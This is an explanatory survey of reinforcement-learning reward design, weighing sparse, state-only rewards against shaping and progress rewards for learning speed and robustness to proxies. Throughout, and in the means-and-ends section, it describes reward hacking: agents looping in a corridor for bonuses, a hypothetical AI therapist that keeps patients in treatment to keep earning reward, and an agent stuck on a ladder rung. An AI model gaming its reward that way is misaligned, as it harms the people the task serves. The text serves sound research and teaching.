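# The learning speed lost by sparse, state-only rewards, and whether it buys robustness to proxies

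## Rewards, learning speed and proxies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or the learner, improves at a task by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result, and receives a number, the reward, that scores it. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore explain in *Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field, that this differs from learning from worked examples because the learner sees the immediate reward and the next situation but is not told which action would have been best in the long run. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, more recently, large language models.

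A reward defines the task, since training pushes behaviour towards whatever scores well, and it is also the learner's main source of feedback. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) covers only which tasks a reward can express and sets aside its role in learning, but a designer training a robot has to consider both. A reward given only for the finished result may define the task perfectly and still give the learner almost no feedback. Extra rewards for progress or for particular actions usually speed up learning, but they also create new ways to score well without doing the task.

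### A corridor, and the standard definitions

In one example, a learner starts at one end of a corridor of $N$ cells, each with two buttons. One button moves the learner forward one cell and the other sends it back to the start. Which button does which varies from cell to cell, and the learner initially has no information about the arrangement. The $N$th correct press in a row takes the learner out of the far end, gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Every other press gives a reward of 0.

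Researchers have long used corridors like this as test cases. Koenig and Simmons (1996) call a world a "reset state space" if every state except the start has an action leading back to the start. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) includes a harsher variant, the "combination lock", in which a wrong action ends the attempt.

The formal model is the Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states (the cells) and $A$ is the set of actions (the buttons). $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$; in the corridor it is always 0 or 1. $R$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

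A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it produces a stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the return is their discounted sum:

$$G = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t$$

Kaelbling and colleagues say $\gamma$ can be interpreted as an interest rate, the probability of surviving another step, or a mathematical trick to keep an infinite sum finite. In the corridor, it is also the only incentive to arrive early, because without it a late arrival gives the same total reward as an early one.

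The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ after that. For the best possible policy, with stars in place of $\pi$, they satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

With ten cells and $\gamma = 0.9$, the last cell has value 1 and the start has value $0.9^9$, about 0.39. A wrong press at the start wastes one step, so its Q-value is $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35. A wrong press in the last cell has the same Q-value, but the correct button there is worth 1.

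If the learner knew the Q-values, it could press the button with the higher one, but it has to estimate them. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of guesses and after each step moves the entry for $(s,a)$ a little way towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. If the table starts at zero, no update changes anything until the learner first reaches the goal, because every reward and every guess is 0. As *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) puts it, the agent "explores randomly until the goal is encountered by accident". (Exploration is how a learner picks actions whose results it does not yet know.) The first arrival changes only the entry for the correct button in the last cell. The entry for the cell before it can change only on a later visit, and so on back to the start. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes both the wait for any nonzero reward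 and the difficulty of then working out which of many actions earned it.

### Measuring how fast a learner learns

Kaelbling and colleagues list several measures of learning speed and call them incompatible. They describe a guarantee of eventually reaching the best policy as "reassuring, but useless in practical terms". Other measures include the time taken to get near the best policy, performance after a fixed time, and regret, which is the reward lost by learning instead of behaving optimally from the start.

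Sample complexity belongs with the time to get near the best policy. It is the number of interactions or attempts a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Strehl, Li and Littman (2012), in *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees*, keep it apart from memory and from computation, and they take an exact version from earlier work by Kakade. Choose a tolerance $\epsilon$. Then count the time steps $t$ at which the learner's current policy $\mathcal{A}_t$ falls short of the best by more than that tolerance:

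$$V^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t) < V^*(s_t) - \epsilon$$

In the ten-cell corridor with $\epsilon = 0.1$, random pressing falls short by more than 0.1 in every cell, so every step spent under such a policy counts.

An algorithm can make up for less experience with more computation. Kaelbling and colleagues compare algorithms on a maze of 3,277 states, a shortest-path problem equivalent to a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Q-learning took 531,000 steps to converge. Dyna, which also builds a model of the maze and practises on it between real steps, took 62,000 steps but used nearly six times as much computation. How much a sparse reward slows learning therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the reward, so any figure for the slowdown has to be reported with the algorithm used.

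### What a reward can depend on

The literature writes the reward function in three ways.

- $R(s)$ depends on the state alone. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use this form for a person's terminal goals, the things wanted for their own sake. A heating controller that earns 1 for each minute the room is at 20 degrees has such a reward.
- $R(s,a)$ depends on the action as well, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adopts it as its standard notation. The heating controller has a reward of this kind once the designer subtracts a charge for the burner setting it picks.
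- $R(s,a,s')$ also takes in the state that results. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give it as the most general form. An example is pay for each degree by which the room warmed during the minute, less the charge for the burner setting.

The notation is a poor guide to whether the designer is rewarding actions. Skalse and colleagues note that, in a fixed environment, averaging $R(s,a,s')$ over the possible next states turns it into a function of $s$ and $a$ only. In the corridor, this turns "1 for getting out of the far end" into, say, "1 for pressing the left button in the last cell". Both versions have the same best policy. But if somebody rewires the last cell so that the left button leads back to the start, the original reward function still rewards getting out, while the rewritten one rewards the learner every time it presses the button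 and returns to the start. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the general result that the two forms are equivalent only relative to one particular transition function.

A reward is state-only if it can be computed from the state of the world, before and after a move if necessary, without a record of which action the learner took. An action term is a part of the reward that depends on the action itself, such as a penalty for energy use, a penalty for each step, or a reviewer's approval of the move.

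### Three properties that come apart

Advice to "just reward the outcome" tends to combine three recommendations: leave out action terms, keep the reward sparse, and don't add shaping. A sparse reward is zero, or constant, almost everywhere and changes only at rare events such as success, while a dense reward varies at most steps. Reward shaping means adding rewards to the task reward to speed up learning. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) writes this as $R + F$, where $R$ is the task reward and $F$ is the added reward. The learner trains on the sum, but the designer still judges it on $R$.

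Standard test problems show that the three can occur separately. The Farama Foundation, which maintains many of these problems, publishes a robot-arm task with a choice of sparse or dense reward. The sparse reward depends on whether the tip of the arm is within 5 centimetres of a target, and the dense reward is minus the distance to the target. Neither includes an action term, so a state-only reward can be dense.

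Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* has the opposite combination. An underpowered car has to reach a flag on a hill, and it receives −1 at every time step until it gets there. This penalty for acting is the same whether the car rolls towards the flag or away from it, so it carries no information about direction. It can still help exploration by making actions already tried look worse than untried ones. Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* replaces the flat penalty with one of 0.1 times the square of the action, and adds a reward of 100 at the goal. The penalty varies from step to step with the car's effort, so a car that never moves receives none. Designers also combine distance and effort terms. Farama Foundation's two-jointed "reacher" arm receives a penalty for its distance from the target and another for large actions.

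The flat step penalty is on the border between action terms and state-only rewards. Koenig and Simmons, in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, describe it as "penalizing the agent for action executions", which makes it an action term. But *Tiered Reward* (2022) writes the same penalty as a function of the state, −1 everywhere except at the goal. The two forms are equivalent because every action gets the same penalty. An energy penalty can be written this way only if the state records the energy used.

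Whether a reward term counts as shaping depends on what the designer wants, so the formula alone can't settle it. A penalty for using electricity is part of the task if the designer pays the bill, but it is shaping if it is there only to discourage flailing early in training. The table sorts some rewards for the corridor, assuming that the designer cares about getting out, and about time or electricity only where the last column mentions them.

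| Reward in the corridor | Action term | Sparse | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for getting out | no | yes | no |
| 1 for getting out, 0.05 for each entry to the middle cell | no | yes | yes |
| 1 for getting out, minus 0.01 per cell still to go, at every step | no | no | yes |
| −1 for every press until the learner is out | yes | yes | no, if time matters |
| 1 for getting out, minus the electricity used, which differs by button | yes | no | no, if the bill matters |

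### Proxies and reward hacking

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a designer rewards in place of what they want. Reward hacking is scoring well on the reward given while doing badly at what the designer wants.

To speed up learning in the corridor, a designer might add a bonus for every move to the next cell, including the last move out. With ten cells, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a bonus of 0.1, walking straight out has a return of about 1.04. The best alternative is to advance nine cells, deliberately press the wrong button to return to the start, and repeat this forever. Its return is about 0.94, so the bonus doesn't change the best policy. With a bonus of 0.2, the returns are about 1.69 for walking out and 1.88 for looping, so the best policy under the new reward never leaves the corridor and has a return of zero on the original reward.

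Skalse and colleagues turn this into a definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

so that a switch from one policy to the other improves the proxy and damages the real thing. That is a strict standard, since one such pair of policies is enough even if no training run would ever find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) asks for actual harm. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts as reward hacking only those cases where optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy had it. Circling the corridor qualifies under this definition too, with random pressing as the base: random pressing does get out now and then.

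The bonus in that example depends only on the learner's previous and current cells, so leaving out action terms would not have prevented the loop. A reward can also be sparse and state-only, given only for results, and still not match the intended goal. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean three rooms that matter equally, but the designer rewards only a clean attic. The proxy then ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

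### The question

Suppose two runs train the same learner in the same environment, one on a sparse, state-only reward and the other on a reward with progress or action terms added. Both are judged by a task reward $R$ that captures what the designer wants. How many more interactions does the sparse run need to reach the same level of $R$, and for which learners? How much less often, or less badly, does it produce a policy that scores well in training but poorly on $R$?

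Judging both runs by $R$ makes the comparison fair. A learner that quickly masters the loop in the corridor never reaches any positive level of $R$, so by this measure it is infinitely slow. Bahrpeyma similarly divides the theory of shaping into two questions, which are when a solution to the shaped problem still solves the original and when the shaped problem is easier to solve. Theorists have answered the first under stated conditions but have done much less on the second, so guarantees about the final policy are easier to find than figures for learning speed.

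There are three main views in this debate. The first is that designers should reward only the end result and accept slower learning, because a learner can collect any reward for a means to that result without ever achieving it. The second is that hard tasks can't be learned from such sparse feedback, so designers should reward progress and have people, models or rules judge individual steps. The third is that designers can speed up learning without changing the task if the extra reward is the discounted change in a score assigned to states, which provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

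## The case for rewarding only the end result

The best-known statement of this view is in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (1998). They write that the reward signal is "not the place" for a designer's own knowledge of how to do the task, and that designers should use it to specify what they want and leave the method to the learner. They warn that if designers also reward subgoals, the agent "might find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal". Marklund and colleagues, who quote the passage, add that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give similar advice in their textbook on artificial intelligence.

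Rewarding only the end result is easy in chess. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives every winning position a reward of 1, every losing position −1 and every other position 0. A player cares about the queen only as far as it helps to win, so the reward should not count it. A designer can still use the knowledge that queens are valuable, for instance by starting the program with value estimates that count a queen as an advantage, which changes where learning begins without changing the definition of success.

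A reward can follow the maxim without being sparse. The heating controller that earns 1 for every minute at 20 degrees has a dense reward, and it follows the maxim because the warm room is the end itself. The reward can also include action terms, since an owner who pays for fuel really does want less of it burnt. The maxim excludes only rewards for means. In a task like chess, where the end comes once, a reward for ends alone is bound to be sparse, and this slows learning.

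Marklund and colleagues built an example to show that even a small reward for a sensible intermediate step can do serious harm. Without such an example, the maxim is only a warning about what might happen, and a designer could reasonably reply that a small reward will do small harm at worst.

### A small reward for a means

The example has three states and two actions, *move* and *stay*. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which has a reward of 0 per step. If it chooses *move* there, it has a small probability $\epsilon$ of reaching a middle state and otherwise remains where it is. The middle state has a reward of −1, and *move* leads from there to the goal, which has a large reward $M$. From the goal, the agent always returns to the common state. *Stay* keeps it in the common or the middle state. There is no discounting, and the person ranks policies by average reward per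 step.

The best policy always moves. Each round then takes $1/\epsilon$ steps on average in the common state and one step in each of the others, and earns $M - 1$. The average reward is therefore

$$r_* = \frac{M-1}{1/\epsilon + 2} = \frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}.$$

With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/50$, a round lasts 52 steps and earns 19, or about 0.37 per step. The worst policy moves to the middle state and stays there, which earns −1 per step.

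Suppose the designer wants to encourage the agent to pass through the middle state and sets the reward there to 1, a twentieth of the reward at the goal. Under this proxy, a full round earns 21 in 52 steps, about 0.40 per step, while staying in the middle state earns 1 per step. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to stay in the middle state, one step short of the goal. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible.

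How large does the middle reward have to be? In their appendix Marklund and colleagues derive the condition, which with 0 in the common state comes to

$$\hat r(\text{middle}) > \frac{\epsilon\, \hat r(\text{goal})}{1+\epsilon}.$$

At $\epsilon = 1/50$, any middle reward above 0.39 is enough to change the best policy. At $\epsilon = 1/15$, the value used to draw the example, the threshold is 1.25, so a middle reward of 1 would not change it. At $\epsilon = 1/2$, the threshold is 6.7. The danger depends heavily on how long the agent must wait for another chance at the goal.

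### Conflating reward with value

The general version of the argument compares a state's reward with its value, which is the total reward, in excess of the long-run average, that the best policy can expect from that state onwards. With the numbers above and the common state's value set at 0, the middle state has a value of 18.3 and the goal has a value of 19.6. The middle state is unpleasant to be in, but it is worth almost as much as the goal because it is only one step away. Someone scoring the three states could easily give the middle one a good mark.

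Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if there are constants $c > 0$ and $k$, and a number $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1, such that

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta V_*.$$

$\beta$ is the degree of conflation. The constants only rescale and shift the proxy, without changing how it ranks policies. At $\beta = 1$, the proxy is the value function. The proxy that assigns 1 to the middle state has a $\beta$ of about 0.10, which is above the threshold of roughly 0.07 where staying becomes optimal in this example.

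Their Theorem 1 states that this happens however slight the conflation. For any minimum degree $\beta_* > 0$, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, every policy that is optimal for the proxy has a true average reward of −1. The proof assumes $\epsilon < \beta_*/3$ and $M > 9/\beta_*^2$. These bounds are conservative. For a degree of 0.1 they require $M$ above 900, though the worked example fails at $M = 20$.

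Two properties of the environment cause the failure. Some states have high reward but the agent can't visit them often, and other states have high value and are easy to stay in or return to, but have rewards well below average. Many ordinary tasks are like this, because finishing a task usually ends it. The corridor with a bonus of 0.2 per cell is similar, since the agent can collect the bonuses repeatedly but getting out ends the attempt.

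Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A therapist may begin by asking a patient to wait a minute before washing their hands, then longer. Rewarding each short delay favours a program that keeps prompting short delays and never moves on, because a cured patient leaves and the reward stops. The provider would notice and patch this fault, but the next intermediate goal might need another patch.

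### The same mistake in rewards learned from people

Learning the reward from people's choices may not avoid the problem, because people choose means as well as ends. In the paper's opening example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. An assistant that sees only this choice can't tell whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and is thinking of her health.

The standard method, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, shows people two short clips of behaviour and asks which they prefer. It then fits a reward on the assumption that people compare the rewards collected within each clip. In an example from Van Roy's notes, a robot moves around a grid with treasure in one corner. The method assumes that a person is indifferent between any two clips that don't reach the treasure, but real people prefer the clip in which the robot heads towards it.

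Suppose each clip shows a single move, and both clips start in the same state but end in states $x$ and $y$. A person who looks ahead picks the first clip with probability $\sigma(V_*(x) - V_*(y))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The method assumes this probability is $\sigma(\hat r(x) - \hat r(y))$. With unlimited data, the fit makes the two probabilities equal, so $\hat r(x) - \hat r(y) = V_*(x) - V_*(y)$. If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through others, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. This is Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 2, and it means the degree of conflation is 1.

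In the three-state example, a reward learned this way leads to the worst policy whenever $M > (1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$. This threshold is about 1.02 at $\epsilon = 1/50$ and still only 2.33 at $\epsilon = 1/2$, so a fully conflated reward can lead to the worst policy even when the goal is fairly easy to revisit. With longer clips, the method recovers a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment there too, but their proof covers only the single-move case.

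Their main real evidence comes from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. Van Roy describes a remedy that changes the assumption about how people choose between clips. The fitted model credits each clip with the value of its final state as well as the rewards inside it, and learns both the reward and value functions from people's choices.

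### What the means-and-ends argument leaves open

Marklund and colleagues prove Theorem 1 only for the three-state example, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings. The theorem also covers only the policy that is best under the proxy, not how often a learner would find that policy or how much sooner it would learn something useful along the way. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues on evolved reward functions, which often reward means, or intermediate goals, because this speeds up learning. Biologists explain hardwired desires for food and play in the same way.

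The argument also gives no reason to avoid dense rewards or action terms as such. The damaging proxy in the three-state example is state-only, and so is the value function that preference learning recovers. By contrast, the optimal advantage, defined as $A_*(s,a) = Q_*(s,a) - V_*(s)$, measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. In the ten-cell corridor it is 0 for every correct press, −0.04 for a wrong press in the first cell and −0.65 for a wrong press in the last. Used as a reward, it is dense and depends on the action, and it immediately distinguishes a correct press from a wrong one. Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged, although they also found that agents trained on learned approximations of it did poorly. Potential-based shaping is built on the idea of rewarding the change in state value instead of being in a state,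 which also removes the reason to stay put.

By this argument, a designer with a perfect advantage function could use it as the reward and the agent would learn quickly, but problems would arise when the environment changed.

### Rewards that survive a change of surroundings

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a separate argument for state-only rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, including any potential-based shaping of the true one, so an algorithm may recover a shaped version with no sign that anything is wrong. A shaped reward does no harm in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, and can even speed up learning there, but it can fail in other environments, much as the action-based reward did in the rewired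 corridor.

In their example, an agent starts in state $S$, where button $a$ leads to state $A$ and button $b$ leads to $B$. Returning from $A$ earns a reward of 1 and returning from $B$ earns −1, so the best policy is to press $a$, return, and repeat. A second reward function, which gives 1 for pressing $a$, −1 for pressing $b$ and 0 for returning, explains this behaviour equally well. If the buttons' destinations are swapped, so that $a$ leads to $B$, the agent still presses $a$ under the second reward and visits the bad state every time.

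Fu and colleagues call a reward $r'$ disentangled with respect to a true reward $r$ and a set of possible dynamics if $r'$ and $r$ have the same optimal policy under every member of the set. The dynamics are the transition probabilities, such as which button leads where.

If the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward that passes this test for all dynamics can't depend on the action. Under some dynamics, every action in a given state leads to the same next state, so the true reward makes those actions equally good. A learned reward that is higher for one of them creates a preference where there should be none, so it fails the test under those dynamics.

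Fu and colleagues go further in Theorem 5.2, where they claim that the reward must be a function of the current state only. As printed, the theorem is too strong. For any score $\Phi$ on states, we can add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the true reward, where $s'$ is the state the agent actually reaches. This lowers every optimal Q-value in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the new reward has the same best policy as the true reward under any dynamics. The three-state proof covers only rewards written in terms of the state and the action. With that correction, the result fits the broader meaning of "state-only", which allows a reward to compare the states before and after a move.

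Their Theorem 5.1 runs in the other direction. It guarantees that a learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics, given four assumptions:

- The true reward depends only on the current state.
- The learned reward does too.
- The learned reward reproduces the optimal policy exactly in the training environment.
- The training environment links all its states, where two states count as linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such links joins them.

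The last assumption can fail in simple cases. A chess piece that has to move one square sideways or forwards at every step always changes colour, so nothing links the white squares to the black ones. Letting the piece stand still fixes this. The proof shows that any hidden shaping would have to give the same score to all the states reachable from a given state. When all states are linked, the score must therefore be the same in every state, so the shaping adds only a constant to the reward.

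### The transfer experiments

AIRL, the algorithm Fu and colleagues proposed, trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and builds the reward from two functions, one for the reward of a state and another to absorb any shaping. They proved that in deterministic environments where the true reward depends only on the state, the first function recovers the true reward and the second recovers the value function, each up to a constant. The method therefore separates reward from value, which ordinary preference learning mixes.

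The first test used small random environments with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward and remained optimal when the transition probabilities changed. The version that could depend on actions did only slightly better than random behaviour after the change.

In a second test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze. Between training and testing, the experimenters moved the opening in the wall from one side to the other. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that included actions encouraged the old route, which was now blocked.

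The third test used a simulated four-legged "ant". Fu and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations of it running, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on that reward. Averaged over five runs, state-only AIRL scored 130.3, and the ant learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs. A policy copied directly from the healthy ant scored −58.8. Training on the true reward scored 315.5, so state-only AIRL reached about two fifths of that score. An older algorithm, GAN-GCL, had also learned poorly in the original environments, and leaving actions out of its reward barely changed its score here (−44.8 with them, −43.4 without).

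State-only rewards had a price when nothing changed. On four standard tasks, with the same 50 demonstrations, AIRL scored as follows (higher is better):

| Task | Reward may depend on actions | State-only reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 |
| Ant | 1238.6 | 1089.3 | 1537.9 |
| Swimmer | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 1839.8 | 891.9 | 1811.2 |

Three of the losses are modest, but the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, lost half its score.

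*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) repeated the ant test with other algorithms. Its own method scored 141.1, and an older one, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, scored 145.5. Both used state-only rewards, so AIRL is not the only method that can transfer. But the comparison didn't include a version with actions, so it can't show how much the state-only form contributed. The paper also rebuilt AIRL on a newer training algorithm, and even after extensive tuning, this version never reached a fifth of the expert's score on standard tasks.

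### What later work changed

Restricting rewards to states is one way to identify an expert's reward, and observing several experts is another. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, in its setting, one expert in one environment is not enough to identify the reward, but several experts who share a reward and face different dynamics can identify it up to a constant. That is enough to train an optimal policy in a new environment, without excluding actions from the reward in advance. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that this precision matters, because knowing a state-action reward only up to potential-based shaping does not guarantee good behaviour in other environments.

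These guarantees assume that the experts act optimally. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a two-state example where they are only nearly optimal. Two experts acting under different dynamics satisfy the condition for identifying the reward, yet optimizing the learned reward in a new environment loses about 4.8, where staying in the rewarded state forever would be worth 10. This assumption may be much less accurate for real people. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that no realistic model of how preferences produce behaviour will ever be free of error.

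State-only rewards are not immune to differences in dynamics either. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied a learner that tries to visit the same states as an expert whose world works differently. They left actions out of the reward because the quality of an action depends on the dynamics, and they still found that the mismatch could cost the learner up to

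$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d(T^L, T^E),$$

where $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $d$ is the largest difference between the two worlds' transition probabilities, summed over next states, for any state and action. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, a difference of 0.1 allows a loss of 9 out of a possible 10. Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight, so some worlds really are that unforgiving.

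The case from changed surroundings is therefore good but narrow. It concerns rewards that an algorithm infers from behaviour, and there a state-only reward protects against changes in the world, not against mistakes in the reward. Theorem 5.1 assumes that the learned reward already produces the right behaviour in training, and a conflated reward like the one in the three-state example doesn't meet that condition. The theorem also assumes that the designer cares only about states, so it doesn't help a designer who cares about electricity that the state doesn't record. If the reward is wrong, leaving out the actions doesn't correct it. For example, a robot rewarded only for a clean attic has a state-only reward, and it will neglect the other two rooms in any house.

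## The case for rewarding progress and judging steps

Researchers who reject the advice to reward only the end result give two reasons. One is speed, since Bahrpeyma still counts sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning. The other is safety, since training on the result alone reinforces any route to it, including routes no person would approve. These researchers therefore want people or models to judge the steps.

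### The reward horizon

In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) argue that shaping speeds up learning by shortening the reward horizon, the number of decisions a learner must make before it gets accurate feedback. In the ten-cell corridor with a single reward for getting out, the reward horizon is 10, because no shorter run of presses from the start earns a reward. A bonus of 0.1 for each move forward cuts it to 1, because the learner can try both buttons in a cell and see immediately which is better.

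Formally, an environment has a reward horizon of $h$ if, in the states that the best policy visits, a learner can identify the best first action by considering only the next $h$ steps. The best plan's lead over its rivals must also be large enough, relative to the random variation in their returns, to detect in a reasonable number of trials. A reward at every step therefore doesn't shorten the horizon if it is mostly noise.

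The horizon matters because the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. Laud and DeJong count up to $k^{h-1}|A|^h$ plans of length $h$ when there are $|A|$ actions, each leading to at most $k$ different states. In the corridor, $k = 1$ and $|A| = 2$, so there are two plans to compare at a horizon of 1 and 1,024 at a horizon of 10.

Their algorithm takes $h$ as given and works outwards from the start. In each new state it tries every plan of length $h$ equally often, keeps the first action of the best one, and marks the state as known. It stops after enough attempts in a row have passed only through known states. The number of attempts it needs is exponential in $h$ and depends on the size of the "critical region", the set of states that a good policy is likely to visit, rather than on the total number of states, so a huge maze with good signposts can take no more attempts than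 a small one.

Laud and DeJong proved this only for their own algorithm, so they tested ordinary Q-learning in an experiment. A simulated two-legged walker had about 30 actions per attempt to walk as far as it could. They took the best shaping reward from their earlier work and varied how often the learner received it, each time giving the average reward over the interval. They averaged the results over ten runs.

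| Shaping reward paid | Attempts before the average distance reached 11 metres |
|---|---|
| after every action | 1,400 |
| every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| never | 7,000 |

The comparison is fair in that it measures distance walked, which is the task itself, rather than the shaping reward. The full benefit was a factor of five. But a delay 15 times as long only about tripled the number of attempts, which is much slower than exponential growth. The bound describes a learner that tries every short plan, which Q-learning does not do. The experiment also used a shaping reward already known to work well. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that a shorter horizon also sped up learning in a grid world with random transitions.

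### Using a rough estimate of value

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) note that engineers mostly ignore the efficient exploration methods theorists have designed and write detailed rewards instead. They argue that this is likely because even the best general-purpose exploration method must visit every state at least once in the worst case, while an engineer often knows roughly where the goal is.

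To make "roughly" precise, they suppose that the designer can supply an estimate $\widetilde V$ of the optimal value function that is correct to within a factor $\beta$:

$$\widetilde V(s) \le V^*(s) \le \beta\, \widetilde V(s) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

At $\beta = 1$ the estimate is perfect. At $\beta = 2$ a state may be worth up to twice what the estimate gives.

They add this estimate to UCBVI, an existing algorithm that counts what happens after each action, builds a model of the environment from the counts, and plans with the model. UCBVI also adds an exploration bonus to actions it has seldom tried. The bonuses keep its value estimates too high until it has evidence to lower them, which leads it to try those actions. The new version, UCBVI-Shaped, uses $\widetilde V$ in two places.

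The first is the size of the bonus. If an attempt lasts $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, a learner with no other information must allow that any state could be worth as much as $H$. Its bonus for an action it has tried $N$ times is therefore about $H/\sqrt N$. UCBVI-Shaped replaces $H$ with a multiple of $\beta\widetilde V$, taken over the states that the action is likely to lead to. Where the estimate $\widetilde V$ is low, the bonus is small and soon stops attracting the learner.

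The second is a ceiling on the learner's own value estimates, which Gupta and colleagues call clipping:

$$\widehat V(s) = \min\Big(\max_a \widehat Q(s,a),\; \beta\,\widetilde V(s)\Big).$$

The ceiling lets the learner reject an action without exploring what lies beyond it. Suppose that even the highest value the estimate allows for the next state leaves action $a$ worse than the best action:

$$r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\widetilde V(s')\big] < V^*(s).$$

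The learner isn't given $V^*(s)$, but its bonuses keep its estimate for the best action at or above $V^*(s)$. After enough tries, the clipped estimate for $a$ falls below $V^*(s)$, so the learner stops choosing $a$.

In the corridor, the estimate has to be more accurate to catch mistakes that lose less value. In the last cell, a wrong press is worth 0.35 and the correct one is worth 1, so any estimate with $\beta$ below about 2.9 is certain to rule out the wrong button. In the first cell, the values are 0.35 and 0.39, so the same guarantee requires $\beta$ below about 1.1.

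Once the learner rejects an action, it also stops visiting any state it could reach only through that action. The remaining states form the effective state space, $S_{\text{remain}}$. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the agent starts in the middle and the goal is on one side. A learner without guidance explores both halves, while one with a good estimate searches only the half that contains the goal.

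Their main result, in its informal version, bounds the regret over $T$ attempts with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = O\Big(B(\widetilde V, \mathcal M)\,\log(T/\delta) + \text{Regret}_{\text{UCBVI}}(S_{\text{remain}}, A, T)\Big).$$

The first term is the loss from finding out which parts of the environment $\mathcal M$ to ignore. It depends on the environment and the quality of the estimate, and it grows only logarithmically with $T$. The second term is what ordinary UCBVI would lose if only the remaining states existed, and it grows with $\sqrt T$. In the formal version, this term is proportional to the square root of the number of remaining states. Removing half the maze therefore lowers it by about 29 per cent, which halves the number of attempts needed to reach a given average loss per attempt.

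Simulations on small mazes agreed with the theory. Gupta and colleagues made their value estimates by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors. The version with both changes usually learned fastest, and clipping contributed more than the scaled bonuses. The gain was large in a maze with a long irrelevant branch and much smaller in a single corridor, where there was nothing to rule out. Raising $\beta$ from 1.2 to 1.5 made little difference, but very large values hurt learning.

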